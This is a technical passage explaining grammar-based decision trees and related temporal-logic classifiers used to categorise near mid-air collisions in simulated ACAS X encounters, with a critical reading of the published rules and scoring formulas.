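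Readers shouldn't have to infer this. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, re-examined studies that predict civil wars and found that leakage invalidated every claim that complex models beat older statistical ones. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

### Building an expression from a grammar

An ordinary decision tree tests single values, for example whether aircraft 1's vertical rate at second 23 is below 2 feet per second. This works badly for encounters because the same manoeuvre may occur at second 20 in one encounter and second 26 in another. The grammar-based tree instead tests a logical expression about the whole record. Its expressions come from a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for building valid expressions.

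A context-free grammar has four parts. *Terminal* symbols appear in the finished expression, and *nonterminal* symbols are placeholders. *Productions* list what may replace each placeholder, and the *start symbol* is the placeholder that begins every derivation. "Context-free" means that the permitted replacements depend only on the placeholder, not on the symbols around it.

Lee and colleagues give a small example with four attributes. With readable names for the attributes, it looks like this:

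```
Start ::= B
B     ::= Ev | Gl
Ev    ::= F(VB)
Gl    ::= G(VB)
VB    ::= advisory | responding | And | Lt
And   ::= VB ∧ VB
Lt    ::= VR < C
VR    ::= vrate | airspeed
C     ::= 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5
```

The sign ::= means "may become", the bar separates alternatives, and ∧ means "and". B stands for a single true-or-false value, VB for a series of them (one per second), VR for a series of numbers, and C for a constant.

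The *temporal operators* F and G each turn a series into a single value. F ("eventually") is true if the series is true at any second of the record. G ("globally") is true only if the series is true at every second.

Ten replacements produce an expression about an aircraft that has an active advisory while its vertical rate is below 2:

| Replacement | Expression so far |
|---|---|
| Start becomes B | B |
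| B becomes Ev | Ev |
| Ev becomes F(VB) | F(VB) |
| VB becomes And | F(And) |
| And becomes VB ∧ VB | F(VB ∧ VB) |
| First VB becomes advisory | F(advisory ∧ VB) |
| Second VB becomes Lt | F(advisory ∧ Lt) |
| Lt becomes VR < C | F(advisory ∧ (VR < C)) |
| VR becomes vrate | F(advisory ∧ (vrate < C)) |
| C becomes 2 | F(advisory ∧ (vrate < 2)) |

No placeholders remain, so the expression is complete. Choosing Gl at the second step, or 4 at the last, would have given a different valid expression.

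### Evaluating it on a record

Here is an invented record of five seconds. The last two rows show the intermediate steps.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory active | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Vertical rate (ft/s) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Vertical rate < 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Both conditions | no | no | no | no | no |

The bottom row has no "yes", so F(advisory ∧ (vrate < 2)) is false and the record takes the false branch of the tree. A single "yes" would have made the expression true, for example if the vertical rate at second 3 had been 1. G(vrate < 5) is also false because the vertical rate is 9 at second 5.

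Each half of the first expression is true at some point in this record, but never at the same second. The definition of an NMAC relies on the same distinction. Two aircraft can be at the same altitude at second 10, when they are two miles apart, and 400 feet apart horizontally at second 40, when one is 1,000 feet above the other. That is not an NMAC. A correct test has to put both conditions inside one F:

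F((horizontal separation < 500) ∧ (vertical separation < 100)).

Corso and colleagues use G to write the corresponding safety requirement, that at every moment the two separations are not both below their limits. This is the negation of the F form, since "F of a condition" is false exactly when "G of its negation" is true.

The first test in the 2017 tree is whether the vertical rates that the two pilots command always differ by less than 50 feet per second. A record fails this test if the rates differ by 50 or more at even one second.

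### Constants with the right units

The placeholders in the grammar also work as data types. F takes a series of true-or-false values, so no production allows F(airspeed). For ACAS X, the team further divided the numbers by what they measure. The learner compares headings with constants between −180 and 180 degrees, and vertical rates with constants between −80 and 80 feet per second. If both used one pool of constants spread evenly from −180 to 180, more than half of the thresholds for vertical rate would be outside its range, and the learner would waste time on tests that every record passes or every record fails.

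The spacing of thresholds also matters. When Lee and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of Australian Sign Language in 2018, they used ten evenly spaced thresholds across the range of each attribute, leaving the data unchanged. For vertical rates from −80 to 80 feet per second, the same approach would put thresholds about 18 feet per second apart, with none between −8.9 and 8.9. A single comparison could not then separate level flight from a climb of 500 feet per minute (8.3 feet per second). The printed ACAS X rules have thresholds of 1, 10, 20, 30 and 50 feet per second for rates and differences between rates, which look like values picked by hand. A threshold of 50 in a rule need not mark a point where anything special happens, because 46 might fit better but not be on the list.

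Headings of 179 and −179 degrees are only two degrees apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 358. A range of constants doesn't solve this problem, so a designer who wants to compare headings has to add a suitable function to the grammar, which the framework allows.

### Sign, count and implication

The full ACAS X grammar adds "or", "not", the other comparisons, absolute value, subtraction and three operators that need more explanation.

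*Sign* maps a number to −1, 0 or 1, so the vertical rates of two aircraft have the same sign when both are climbing, both are descending or both are exactly level.

*Count* gives the number of seconds at which a condition holds, so a rule can require the condition to last. One printed rule tests whether the target rates of the two aircraft's RAs have the same sign for more than 23 seconds. The target rate is zero when no RA is active, and two zeros have the same sign, so the rule mostly picks out encounters in which the RAs came late, as Lee and colleagues explain. Without that explanation, the rule could be misread as describing a failure of coordination, with both aircraft sent the same way for half the encounter.

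Counts have another weakness once the final seconds are removed, because the records are no longer equally long. An encounter with its CPA at second 39 keeps about 34 seconds of data. One with its CPA at second 25 keeps about 20, so it can never pass a test that requires a count above 23 seconds. If NMACs tend to reach CPA earlier or later than other encounters, the tree can use a count to separate them by that difference. Testing the proportion of seconds instead would avoid most of the problem.

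*Implication* is most useful inside G, where it means "whenever this holds, that holds too". One rule is roughly that whenever pilot 2 has five seconds of response delay left, aircraft 2's vertical rate is within 20 feet per second of aircraft 1's RA target rate. The first half picks out the start of pilot 2's delay, and the second half is a condition on that moment. If the moment never comes, the rule is automatically true. An encounter in which pilot 2 never gets an RA therefore satisfies the rule, as does one in which the rates were close at that moment.

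### From expression to English

To make expressions easier to read, the team wrote a table that pairs each production and attribute with a phrase. F(VB) becomes "at some point, VB", G(VB) becomes "for all time, VB", and `vrate` becomes "vertical rate". Software follows the steps of the derivation and substitutes the phrases. It translates the expression derived above as "at some point, [advisory is active] and [[vertical rate] is less than 2]", using square brackets to show which parts belong together.

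The translation is faithful but literal. "Vertical rate is less than 2" includes every descent, however steep, although it sounds like nearly level flight. The expression needs an absolute value to single out level flight. Negations can also be awkward. One printed rule contains "it is not true that", followed by a phrase about an absolute value below 10, where a person would write that pilot 1 commands a climb or descent of at least 10 feet per second.

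### What the grammar leaves out

A tree can only find patterns that its grammar can express. If the log has no attribute for a quantity, or no operator relates two quantities in the right way, the tree will use the nearest substitute, which may look like an explanation.

Adding more operators makes the number of expressions grow very quickly. The small grammar above has 12 basic conditions, two from Boolean attributes and ten from two numeric attributes with five thresholds each. Putting F or G in front gives 24 expressions without an "and", 288 with one, and 6,912 with two. Many are duplicates, since the order of the conditions around an "and" makes no difference. With dozens of attributes, a richer grammar may contain a better rule that the search never reaches.

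The most serious omission is the order of events. F, G and count depend on whether, or how often, a condition holds, not on when. Shuffling the seconds of a record, while keeping each second's values together, wouldn't change the result of any expression. The tree therefore can't directly distinguish an RA followed by an altitude crossing from a crossing followed by an RA, nor can it test whether a pilot responded within five seconds.

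The grammar can express time only through attributes that already include it, such as the seconds left in a pilot's response delay. A designer can add more of these attributes, such as "seconds since the first RA" or "the aircraft have already crossed in altitude", without complicating the operators.

The other solution is to attach time limits to the operators, as metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic do. The 2018 version mentions metric temporal logic as a possible extension. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used such a grammar to describe failures of a simulated self-driving car. The grammar generates time constants along with the thresholds, so an expression can require a value to stay below 10 from step 5 to step 12.

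Those steps count from the start of the simulation, which suits a driving scenario that always begins in the same way. "Within five seconds of the RA" is harder, because the RA comes at a different time in each encounter. The expression would need one temporal operator inside another:

G(RA issued ⇒ F[0,5](pilot responding)),

where ⇒ means "implies" and the interval starts afresh at each moment that G considers. Signal temporal logic allows this kind of nesting, but Corso and Kochenderfer's grammar does not. Time limits also make the search much larger. A record of 50 steps has 1,275 possible intervals, and each F or G could use any of them.

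sisl's *GBDTs.jl* (2017), an open-source Julia package for learning these trees, takes the user's grammar as an input, so designers can experiment with different grammars.

### Aircraft 1 and aircraft 2

The logs number the two aircraft, and many of the rules refer to these numbers. Thirteen different tests lead to the six NMAC categories in the 2017 version. Four treat the aircraft alike, for example by using the absolute difference in altitude. The other nine refer to a specific aircraft or pilot, as in "pilot 2 is responding to current RA".

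Lee and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the numbers. If the choice was arbitrary, swapping the numbers in any encounter gives an equally valid record, and the tree may put the two records in different categories. Suppose that one pilot responds late in each of 100 near misses, pilot 1 in half of them and pilot 2 in the other half. A test of whether pilot 2 responds in time separates the two halves, even though they have the same cause. The tree is only four tests deep and may have to use another test to identify the second half. Developers could end up with two categories that have the same cause, or with one category of 50 and the remaining 50 scattered among unrelated encounters. An auditor can check for this by swapping the numbers in every record and seeing which encounters change category.

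Symmetric attributes, such as "at least one pilot is responding" or "the larger of the two vertical rates", prevent the split but lose the connection between facts about the same aircraft. Those two attributes don't show whether the responding pilot is also the one climbing faster.

Numbering the aircraft consistently keeps that connection. For instance, aircraft 1 could always be the one that starts higher. However, when both start at nearly the same altitude, a difference of a few feet decides the numbering, and similar encounters can again end up as mirror images.

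A third possibility is to add an operator that evaluates an expression both ways round and is true if either version is. It keeps the connection and needs no tie-breaking, but it doubles the number of evaluations.

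## Learning the tree, and the alternatives to it

A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves and 15 tests, with one test at the top and two, four and eight on the levels below. The tree that Lee and colleagues learned from the ACAS X encounters has all 16 leaves, six of which are NMAC categories. The learner has to pick the 15 tests from the enormous number of expressions that the grammar allows.

### From the top down

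The learner starts with all the records in one group and works as follows:

1. If every record in the group has the same label, or the tree is already four tests deep, it makes a leaf. The leaf takes the most common label among its records.
2. Otherwise it searches the grammar for the expression with the best score on these records.
3. It evaluates that expression on each record, and sends the record down the true branch or the false branch.
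4. It repeats the procedure on each branch.

The learner never changes an earlier test. Most tree learners work this way because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete (Bombara and Belta, 2021, *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*), and no efficient general method is known for NP-complete problems.

Choosing one test at a time can miss pairs of tests that only work together. Suppose NMACs happen exactly when both aircraft climb or both descend. Knowing whether either aircraft alone is climbing then doesn't help predict the outcome, so the learner has no reason to choose either test. A rich grammar helps because its sign operator can compare the signs of the two vertical rates in a single expression, which sorts these encounters perfectly.

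The majority label in step 1 also does not show how mixed a leaf is. If 40 of the 100 encounters in a leaf are NMACs, its label is "no NMAC", even though NMACs are more than four times as common there as in the dataset as a whole. A developer who reads only the NMAC categories will miss those 40 NMACs, so the NMAC rate of every leaf is worth printing.

### Four ways to search the grammar

In the 2017 version, Lee and colleagues compared four methods for step 2. The simplest is Monte Carlo search, which begins with the start symbol, picks every replacement at random, and keeps the best complete expression it has produced. It has a strong bias towards short expressions. In the small example grammar with four attributes, the chance of drawing F(advisory) is ½ × ¼, or one in eight. The chance of drawing F(advisory ∧ (vrate < 2)) is

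½ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ½ × ⅕ = 1/1,280.

The search will therefore evaluate F(advisory) about 160 times for each time it tries the longer expression, and it learns nothing from the repeats.

Adaptive stress testing uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for failures, and the same method can build expressions. The state is the unfinished expression, and each move replaces one placeholder. Over many attempts, the search learns which early replacements tend to lead to good expressions and tries those more often.

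Grammatical evolution stores each expression as a list of numbers. Each number selects an option for the next placeholder, counting from zero. With the small grammar, the list 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 1 gives F(advisory ∧ (vrate < 2)). The program keeps a population of these lists, cuts pairs of lists and swaps their ends, and changes some numbers at random. The drawback is that a number's meaning depends on the numbers before it. If the second number changes from 2 to 3, the list gives F(vrate < 4) and its last two numbers have no effect.

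Genetic programming avoids this by changing the expression's structure directly. It takes two parent expressions, for example F(advisory ∧ (vrate < 2)) and G(airspeed < 4), and swaps parts of the same type. Swapping the two comparisons gives F(advisory ∧ (airspeed < 4)) and G(vrate < 2), both valid. A mutation replaces one part with a new random one. To choose parents, the program draws a few expressions at random and takes the fittest. Corso and Kochenderfer also used genetic programming in their study of a simulated self-driving car.

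Genetic programming produced the most accurate trees in both versions of the ACAS X study, and the team used it for the published categories. But averaged over 20 trials, purely random search was only 0.13 percentage points less accurate in 2017 and 0.10 points less in 2018. Monte Carlo tree search gave slightly simpler rules in 2017 but was the least accurate method, and the 2018 version leaves it out.

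One explanation is that good tests for this dataset are short and easy to find, and another is that all four methods miss the same long expressions. The results don't distinguish between these, and neither version reports how many expressions each method tried. Anyone repeating the work could reasonably start with random search, which takes the least code, and switch only if another method clearly beats it.

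### What the search costs

Most of the computing time goes on evaluating expressions. The total is proportional to

number of records × expressions tried per test × depth.

The number of tests doubles at each level, but together they cover the same 10,000 records, so each level takes about the same amount of computation. If each search tries 10,000 expressions (an invented figure), a tree of depth four needs up to 400 million evaluations, each of one expression on one record.

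A fifth level would add only a quarter to the computing time, but it would double the number of possible leaves to 32, each described by five expressions. The limit of four levels therefore has more to do with keeping the tree readable than with saving computing time.

### The fitness function

Lee and colleagues score an expression E by adding two quantities, and lower scores are better:

f(E) = w₁ × impurity + w₂ × size.

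Size is the number of nodes in the expression's derivation tree, which records the replacements that produced it. Impurity measures how mixed the labels are after the split. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each counts. With weights of 1 and 0.001, for example, an extra condition that adds five nodes is worth including only if it reduces the impurity by more than 0.005. The two versions don't give the weights the team used.

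The impurity measure is *Gini impurity*. If a fraction p of the records in a branch are NMACs, the branch's impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is the chance that two records drawn at random from the branch, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 for a branch with only one label and 0.5 for an even mix.

A split creates two branches, and the learner has to combine their impurities into one number. The formula printed in both versions of the study adds the two impurities. Standard decision trees average them, weighting each branch by its number of records. In the formula on LearnDataSci, a tutorial site, a branch with 90% of the records gets 90% of the weight.

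The difference is very large when one label is rare. The table shows three invented splits of the 10,000 encounters and, for comparison, a test that is true of every record.

| Split | NMACs in first branch | NMACs in second branch | Plain sum | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gathers most NMACs | 700 of 1,000 | 163 of 9,000 | 0.456 | **0.074** |
| B: isolates two NMACs | 2 of 2 | 861 of 9,998 | **0.157** | 0.157 |
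| C: sets aside 5,000 safe encounters | 0 of 5,000 | 863 of 5,000 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| No real split | 863 of 10,000 | none | 0.158 | 0.158 |

Split A is clearly the most useful. Its first branch contains most of the NMACs in the dataset, and 70% of the encounters in that branch are NMACs. The branch holds a tenth of the records and scores 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The rest score about 0.036, so the split's size-weighted average is 0.074.

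With the plain sum, split B scores best because its branch of two records counts as much as its branch of 9,998. Even the test that splits nothing scores better than A and C if the software counts an empty branch as zero. A would score better than B only if its first branch contained the same 700 NMACs but fewer than 50 safe encounters instead of 300.

### Which rule the software probably used

The published results don't fit the plain sum well. In the 2017 trials, the finished trees caught 88.75% of NMACs on average, and 76.88% of the encounters they labeled as NMACs were NMACs. A single test that sorted the encounters this well would put about 766 NMACs in a branch of 996 encounters, and its plain sum would be 0.377. At the top of the tree, the plain sum would rank this test below one that isolates two encounters.

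A learner that followed the printed formula would therefore tend to use up its four levels removing a few encounters at a time, and would be unlikely to catch most of the 863 NMACs. The size penalty wouldn't prevent this, since an expression that splits off only a few encounters can be very short. The software probably had some protection against tiny branches that the printed formula omits, such as weighting branches by size.

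This evidence is indirect, and an auditor should settle the question by finding the impurity function in the code. The choice of package matters because the 2017 version cites GrammarExpts.jl, while sisl's GBDTs.jl dates from October 2017, after that version, and uses a separate package, ExprOptimization.jl, to optimise expressions.

One category in the published tree is a leaf with only two encounters. This doesn't prove that the team used the plain sum, because size weighting can also produce such a leaf at the bottom of the tree, when nearly all the records that reach the last test have the same label and the only improvement left is to separate out two exceptions.

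Tiny leaves are a problem under either rule. A search that tries thousands of expressions will often find one that singles out a pair of records by chance, so a rule based on two encounters is weak evidence of a real pattern. Requiring at least, say, 20 records in every leaf would prevent this, but a rare but real kind of failure would then be merged into a larger category. It may be better to allow tiny leaves and have an expert look at the encounters in them, without relying on the rule.

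### Tuning thresholds and time windows

Bombara and Belta also build a tree from the top down, but their tests come from signal temporal logic, in which F and G apply to a time window. At each node, the learner goes through a short list of templates such as

F[τ₁, τ₂](x > μ),

meaning that x exceeds μ at some time between τ₁ and τ₂. For each template it tunes the threshold and both ends of the window. A second set of templates nests one operator inside another, and can require a condition to last for a certain time once it starts.

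The tuning uses *particle swarm optimisation*, in which many candidate settings move through the range of possible values, each pulled towards the best settings found so far. A simple template has three numbers to tune and a nested one has four, however long the final formula becomes. The thresholds can take any value, whereas the ACAS X learner can only use thresholds from a list.

When scoring a split, Bombara and Belta weight each branch by its share of the records. One of their measures, *misclassification gain*, is how much the split reduces the share of records misclassified by majority label. By this measure, A is much the better of the two invented splits above. It reduces the errors from 863 to 463, a gain of 0.04, while B reduces them only to 861, a gain of 0.0002.

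They tested the method on 2,000 simulated ship tracks, half of them suspicious, such as a detour to an island on the way to the harbour, and on 1,200 simulated runs of a fuel controller for a petrol engine, half of them with faulty sensors. With the simple templates and *information gain*, another impurity measure, the best single test misclassified 23.5% of the ship tracks used for training. The error fell to 0.8% with a tree of depth three and 0.3% with a tree of depth five. The fuel controller results were almost the same.

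Bombara and Belta also *prune* the finished tree, which means merging branches that contribute too little. One fuel controller tree used five tests and got 0.42% of its training records wrong, but 2.50% of the test records. Pruning left this rule for a healthy engine:

G[47.7, 59.7](x₁ > 0.285) ∧ G[8.45, 59.5](x₁ < 0.937),

where x₁ is the reading of the exhaust oxygen sensor. In words, the reading stays above 0.285 for the last 12 seconds of the run and below 0.937 from about second 8 onwards. The shorter rule made more errors in training (2.50%) but fewer in testing (1.67%).

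That improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the error fell only from six runs to four in each test set of 240, and the pruned tree seems to have been chosen using the same test results. The stronger argument for pruning is that a tree with two tests did about as well as one with five. The ACAS X study fixed the depth of its tree in advance and doesn't mention pruning, so the tree may include unnecessary tests.

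Another version of the method updates the tree as new records arrive, which could suit a team that runs simulations every night. It creates a new test only if the gain of the best template exceeds that of the runner-up by

z / √(2n),

where n is the number of records at that leaf, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. On the ship tracks it was wrong 1.95% of the time on average, and in one run it had already reached 2.25% after 420 records.

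Learning a tree for NMACs would take longer because they are rare. If the best test has a gain of 0.04 and the second best has 0.03, the learner needs about 13,500 records at one leaf before the rule allows it to choose between them. Bombara and Belta let the learner choose anyway after a set number of records, but then the confidence level no longer applies.

For ACAS X, trees of this kind would be preferable when timing is the main question. Their time windows are measured from the start of the record, so a developer would first have to reset the clock in each encounter, for example to zero at the first RA. The test F[0, 5](pilot responding) would then check for a response within five seconds of the RA, without nested operators. Encounters without an RA would need separate treatment. The standard templates compare one number with one threshold, so the developer would also have to add quantities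 such as the difference in altitude to the records and code yes-or-no values as 0 and 1.

ModalDecisionTrees, a ready-made package listed on ecosyste.ms and written in Julia like GBDTs.jl, has a similar limit. It learns from time series, images and single values together, but accepts only numeric features and no missing values.

### Evolving one formula instead of a tree

*A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017) describes a method that learns a single formula instead of a tree. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the formula's structure, and a separate statistical method tunes its numbers. The formula can nest temporal operators in any way, and the learned formulas were smaller and easier to read than those of an earlier tree learner. The search can fail if its first generation of formulas is entirely random.

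According to Bombara and Belta, this method made no errors on the ship tracks. They argue that its flexibility has a drawback, because a long formula has many numbers to tune at once and the search uses all the data at every step. In a tree, each test has only a few numbers to tune, and the lower tests involve fewer records.

A more basic drawback for ACAS X is that the method looks for one formula that separates all NMACs from all other encounters, while the developers wanted to know how many kinds of NMAC there are. A single formula is better suited to a monitor that has to raise an alarm, or to a first check on whether any short description covers most of the failures.

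### Choosing all the tests at once

In *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024), Liang, Cardona and colleagues avoid the weakness of choosing one test at a time. They write the whole tree as a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and use a commercial solver to find the best combination of tests, thresholds, windows and labels.

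The program treats records as a flow through the tree, with each test sending a record left or right. A record can enter at the top only if its path leads to a node whose label matches its own, where it exits. Maximising the flow therefore maximises the number of correctly classified records.

Two shortcuts make the problem smaller. For a test such as F[1, 5](x ≥ μ), only the highest value of x in the window matters, so the software calculates it in advance for every record and window, and the solver only has to compare it with μ. Liang and colleagues also drop every G test, which halves the list, because the F test of the opposite condition splits the records in the same way with the branches swapped. The full ACAS X grammar has the same redundancy, since it includes "not" along with F and G.

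On ship tracks like those above, a tree with two tests gave this rule for suspicious ships:

F[13, 59](y ≤ 23.168) ∨ F[50, 59](x ≥ 25.483),

where ∨ means "or". A suspicious ship either strays towards the island at some point or fails to reach the harbour by the end. Liang and colleagues report that the method was consistently more accurate than *boosted* trees, which combine the votes of several small trees.

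They also report 100% accuracy on two other datasets, one of 200 simulated nuclear plant signals in four classes and one of 300 artificial waves. They don't mention holding out any records for testing, so the scores may only mean that the trees fit their training data. The nuclear plant tree has seven tests, each with its own threshold and window, for just 200 records. One test checks only whether the signal is below 0.69 at step 210. It is easy to read, but it is unclear what an engineer would learn about the plant from it.

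The complexity term in the printed objective has the wrong sign. It adds the number of tests to a quantity that the solver maximises, which rewards larger trees instead of penalising them. This didn't affect the experiments because Liang and colleagues set its weight to zero, but it would matter to anyone who implements the method with a nonzero weight.

The main obstacle for ACAS X is the program's size. It needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of record, template and test. With 10,000 records, 15 tests, and two templates for each of 38 attributes, that comes to 11.4 million variables, not counting the other kinds. The objective is also a poor fit for rare events, because a tree that labels every encounter "no NMAC" is 91.4% correct. A developer would have to give NMACs more weight.

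Integer programming is therefore better suited to a few hundred records and a shallow tree. For instance, a developer could use it to look for the best two or three tests to divide the encounters in one branch of a larger tree.

### Explaining one encounter at a time

A decision tree gives every encounter in a leaf the same description. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, propose a classifier that gives each record its own explanation. It starts from a fixed library of temporal-logic formulas, which they call concepts. To build the library, software draws random formulas from a grammar and keeps each one only if it behaves differently enough from those already chosen.

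The classifier then computes the *robustness* of each concept for a record, which is the margin by which the record satisfies or fails the concept. For the concept "the altitude difference is below 100 feet at some point", the robustness is 80 if the smallest difference in the record is 20 feet, and −50 if it is 150 feet.

Next, the classifier compares the robustness with what is normal for the other classes. Suppose encounters without an NMAC have an average robustness of 20 on this concept, with a standard deviation of 30. A record with a robustness of 80 is then two standard deviations above that average, which counts as evidence for an NMAC. A small neural network gives more weight to the concepts that the record satisfies most strongly and combines all the evidence into a prediction.

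The explanation for one record joins its most influential concepts with "and". To explain a whole class, the software collects the explanations of all the training records in that class, looks for the simplest set that covers those records, and joins them with "or". The result is the closest equivalent to a list of NMAC categories, except that one encounter can match several entries.

Ferfoglia and colleagues say that early results are competitive, but they give no scores. They plan to test the method on the UCR archive of more than 140 time series problems. The explanations can differ from the conditions that the classifier used, because the software simplifies the chosen formulas and adjusts their thresholds after the classifier has made its prediction. A developer should run the simplified rule on the records to check that it still separates them.

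If the tests go well, this approach would be useful for investigating a single puzzling encounter. For sorting hundreds of NMACs, the tree has the advantage that the rules that explain its classifications are the same rules it uses to make them.

### Rules about any pair of aircraft

*Inductive logic programming* learns a set of if-then rules from examples and known facts. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. A hypothetical rule for runways is that A and B conflict if A is on runway R and B has clearance to land on R.

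A and B in such a rule can stand for any two aircraft. With the ACAS X logs, many of the tree's tests refer to aircraft 1 or aircraft 2, which may split one kind of failure into two. A rule that begins "one aircraft has an RA to climb and the other is above it" avoids this by covering both numberings, and it still distinguishes the two aircraft. It also extends easily to encounters with three or more aircraft.

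In inductive logic programming, the conditions of a rule have to be facts, but the ACAS X records consist mostly of numbers that change every second. When Lee and colleagues reviewed the field in 2017, earlier uses of the method for readable classification had involved static data. A developer would first have to turn each record into a list of events, such as "RA issued to A at second 20" or "A and B cross in altitude at second 22". Choosing those events takes as much judgement as writing a grammar, and the rules can't include anything missing from the list. The extra work makes most sense when the order of events matters or when encounters involve several aircraft.

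## Reading the six kinds of near miss the tree found

Six of the tree's 16 leaves are labeled NMAC. To describe each leaf, Lee and colleagues used "and" to join the four tests on the path to it, then translated the result into English. They also plotted the first five encounters in each category, except category 1, which has only two.

The published descriptions combine the tests with what the team noticed in the plots. An auditor needs to separate the two, because a test result holds for every encounter in the leaf and software can check it, while a feature noticed in five plots may be absent from the leaf's other encounters.

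### From four tests to a description

The 2017 version prints each test with "true" or "false" in front of it. Of the 24 answers that lead to the six categories, 15 are "false", so the reader often has to turn the sentence round:

| Printed answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False: "for all time, A" | At some second, A does not hold |
| False: "at some point, A" | A never holds |
| False: "whenever A, it is also true that B" | At some second, A holds and B does not |
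| False: "the number of times A is greater than 23" | A holds for at most 23 seconds |

All four answers for category 1 are "false". Turned round, they become:

- At some second, the vertical rates that the two pilots command differ by at least 50 feet per second.
- The aircraft never come within 100 feet of each other in altitude.
- At some second, the aircraft are moving the same way vertically while pilot 1 has left the intended path to respond to an RA.
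- Pilot 2 always commands a climb of more than 1 foot per second.

"Never" and "always" apply only up to five seconds before CPA, where the records end.

Categories share their upper tests. Joining the six printed paths gives the first three levels of the tree:

```
Commanded vertical rates always differ by less than 50 ft/s
├─ false: altitudes come within 100 ft at some point
│  ├─ false: whenever both aircraft move the same way
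│  │         vertically, pilot 1 flies the intended path
│  │  ├─ false → category 1
│  │  └─ true  → category 2
│  └─ true: RA target rates have the same sign for over 23 s
│     ├─ false → category 3
│     └─ true  → category 4
└─ true: pilot 2 responds to the current RA at some point
   ├─ false: vertical rates come within 1 ft/s at some point
   │  ├─ false → category 5
   │  └─ true  → no NMAC category
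   └─ true: aircraft 1 gets a crossing RA at some point
      ├─ false → no NMAC category
      └─ true  → category 6
```

A *crossing RA* is one after which the aircraft should pass through each other's altitude. Each path to a category ends with a fourth test, which separates the NMAC leaf from a leaf labeled "no NMAC".

Categories 1 to 4 all depend on the first test being false. Lee and colleagues read a difference of 50 feet per second (3,000 feet per minute) as a sign of aggressive manoeuvring, but it can also occur when both pilots are following their RAs. If one pilot follows an RA to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the other follows an RA to descend at 1,500, their commands differ by exactly 50 feet per second, and the test is false because it requires a difference of less than 50. To find out how often this happens, an auditor could look up the first second at which the difference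 reaches 50 and check whether both pilots were following RAs at the time.

### Categories 1 and 2: separation lost at the last moment

In both of these categories, the aircraft are still more than 100 feet apart in altitude when the record ends. An NMAC requires less than 100 feet, so they must come within that distance in the last five seconds.

In category 1, both aircraft climb with enough altitude between them until the lower one suddenly climbs much faster towards the upper one. In the encounter Lee and colleagues plot, the jump comes at second 34 and the NMAC at second 39. ACAS X instructs one aircraft not to descend, then to climb, then to climb faster, and instructs the other to level off. The team's explanation is that the pilot's five-second delay leaves too little time. This fits the timing, since a pilot who received a first RA at second 34 would start to respond at second 39.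 The upper aircraft also has few options when the threat is climbing from below.

The tests establish that pilot 2 climbs throughout and that pilot 1 is already following an RA at some point while both aircraft climb. Only the plots show which aircraft is lower and which one speeds up, but the category has just two encounters, so the team could look at both.

The encounters in this category seem to involve an implausible manoeuvre. In the 2018 version, Lee and colleagues doubt that any reasonable collision avoidance system could resolve them, and call them extremely rare outside simulation.

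Category 2 encounters also end with violent manoeuvring near CPA, but both aircraft move towards each other at the same time. According to Lee and colleagues, they also keep more altitude between them beforehand than in category 1. Aircraft 1 gets its RA so late that pilot 1 has not begun to respond when the record ends. The fourth answer means that, at some second, pilot 1 commands a climb or descent of at least 10 feet per second while pilot 2's command differs by at least 30 feet per second from the target rate of aircraft 2's RA. The team concludes that pilot 2 is not complying with the RA.

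The test does not fully support that conclusion. The target rate is zero when no RA is active, so a pilot with no RA who is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute (33 feet per second) meets the condition without disobeying any instruction. The third test has a similar gap because it requires pilot 1 to be on the intended path only while the aircraft are moving the same way vertically. Pilot 1 could have responded to an RA while the aircraft were moving in opposite directions.

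The simulator's design makes deliberate disobedience unlikely. The tree study cites Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, for its encounter simulator. If its pilots always obey, as they do in the later stress-testing paper, pilot 2 could fly against a first RA only during the five-second delay, while still following a randomly drawn plan.

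Category 2 is therefore mainly evidence about the pilot model. Real ACAS X issues a traffic alert well before the first RA, but the simulator leaves out its effect on pilots. Lee and colleagues note this omission in their stress-testing paper when discussing a single aircraft that manoeuvres suddenly. The omission matters more when two pilots have to make the same mistake at once.

### Categories 3 and 4: close in altitude before the end

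In categories 3 and 4, the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other in altitude before the record ends. Lee and colleagues describe category 3 as aggressive manoeuvring that happens earlier, brings the aircraft to the same altitude, and usually makes them cross at least once. RAs are then active for most of the encounter. In the plotted example, the vertical rates differ widely at second 25 and the NMAC follows at second 37. One aircraft receives RAs to descend and then to descend faster, and the other receives RAs to climb, to make a crossing climb and to climb faster.

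The rules are less specific about the RAs. The target rates may have the same sign for at most 23 seconds. If CPA is at second 37, the record lasts about 32 seconds, so the signs must differ for at least nine of them. The rules therefore guarantee an active RA on at least one aircraft for only nine seconds, well under half of the encounter.

The order of events is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues place the aggressive manoeuvre before the RAs, but none of the tests establishes that order. An RA to climb on one aircraft and an RA to descend on the other would produce the same difference of 50 feet per second. If the pilots produced the large difference by obeying RAs, category 3 would raise a question about ACAS X's choice of directions rather than the pilots' behaviour.

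The 2017 version does not explain the last test in category 3, but this test may be the most useful one for a developer. It counts the seconds when pilot 1 is responding to a previous RA or an RA alarm occurs on aircraft 2, and category 3 allows at most one. A pilot responds to a "previous" RA only during the three-second delay after ACAS X changes its instruction. The test therefore selects encounters in which ACAS X had made almost no changes by five seconds before CPA. Encounters that had the same results on the first three tests but more of these seconds went to a leaf labeled "no NMAC".

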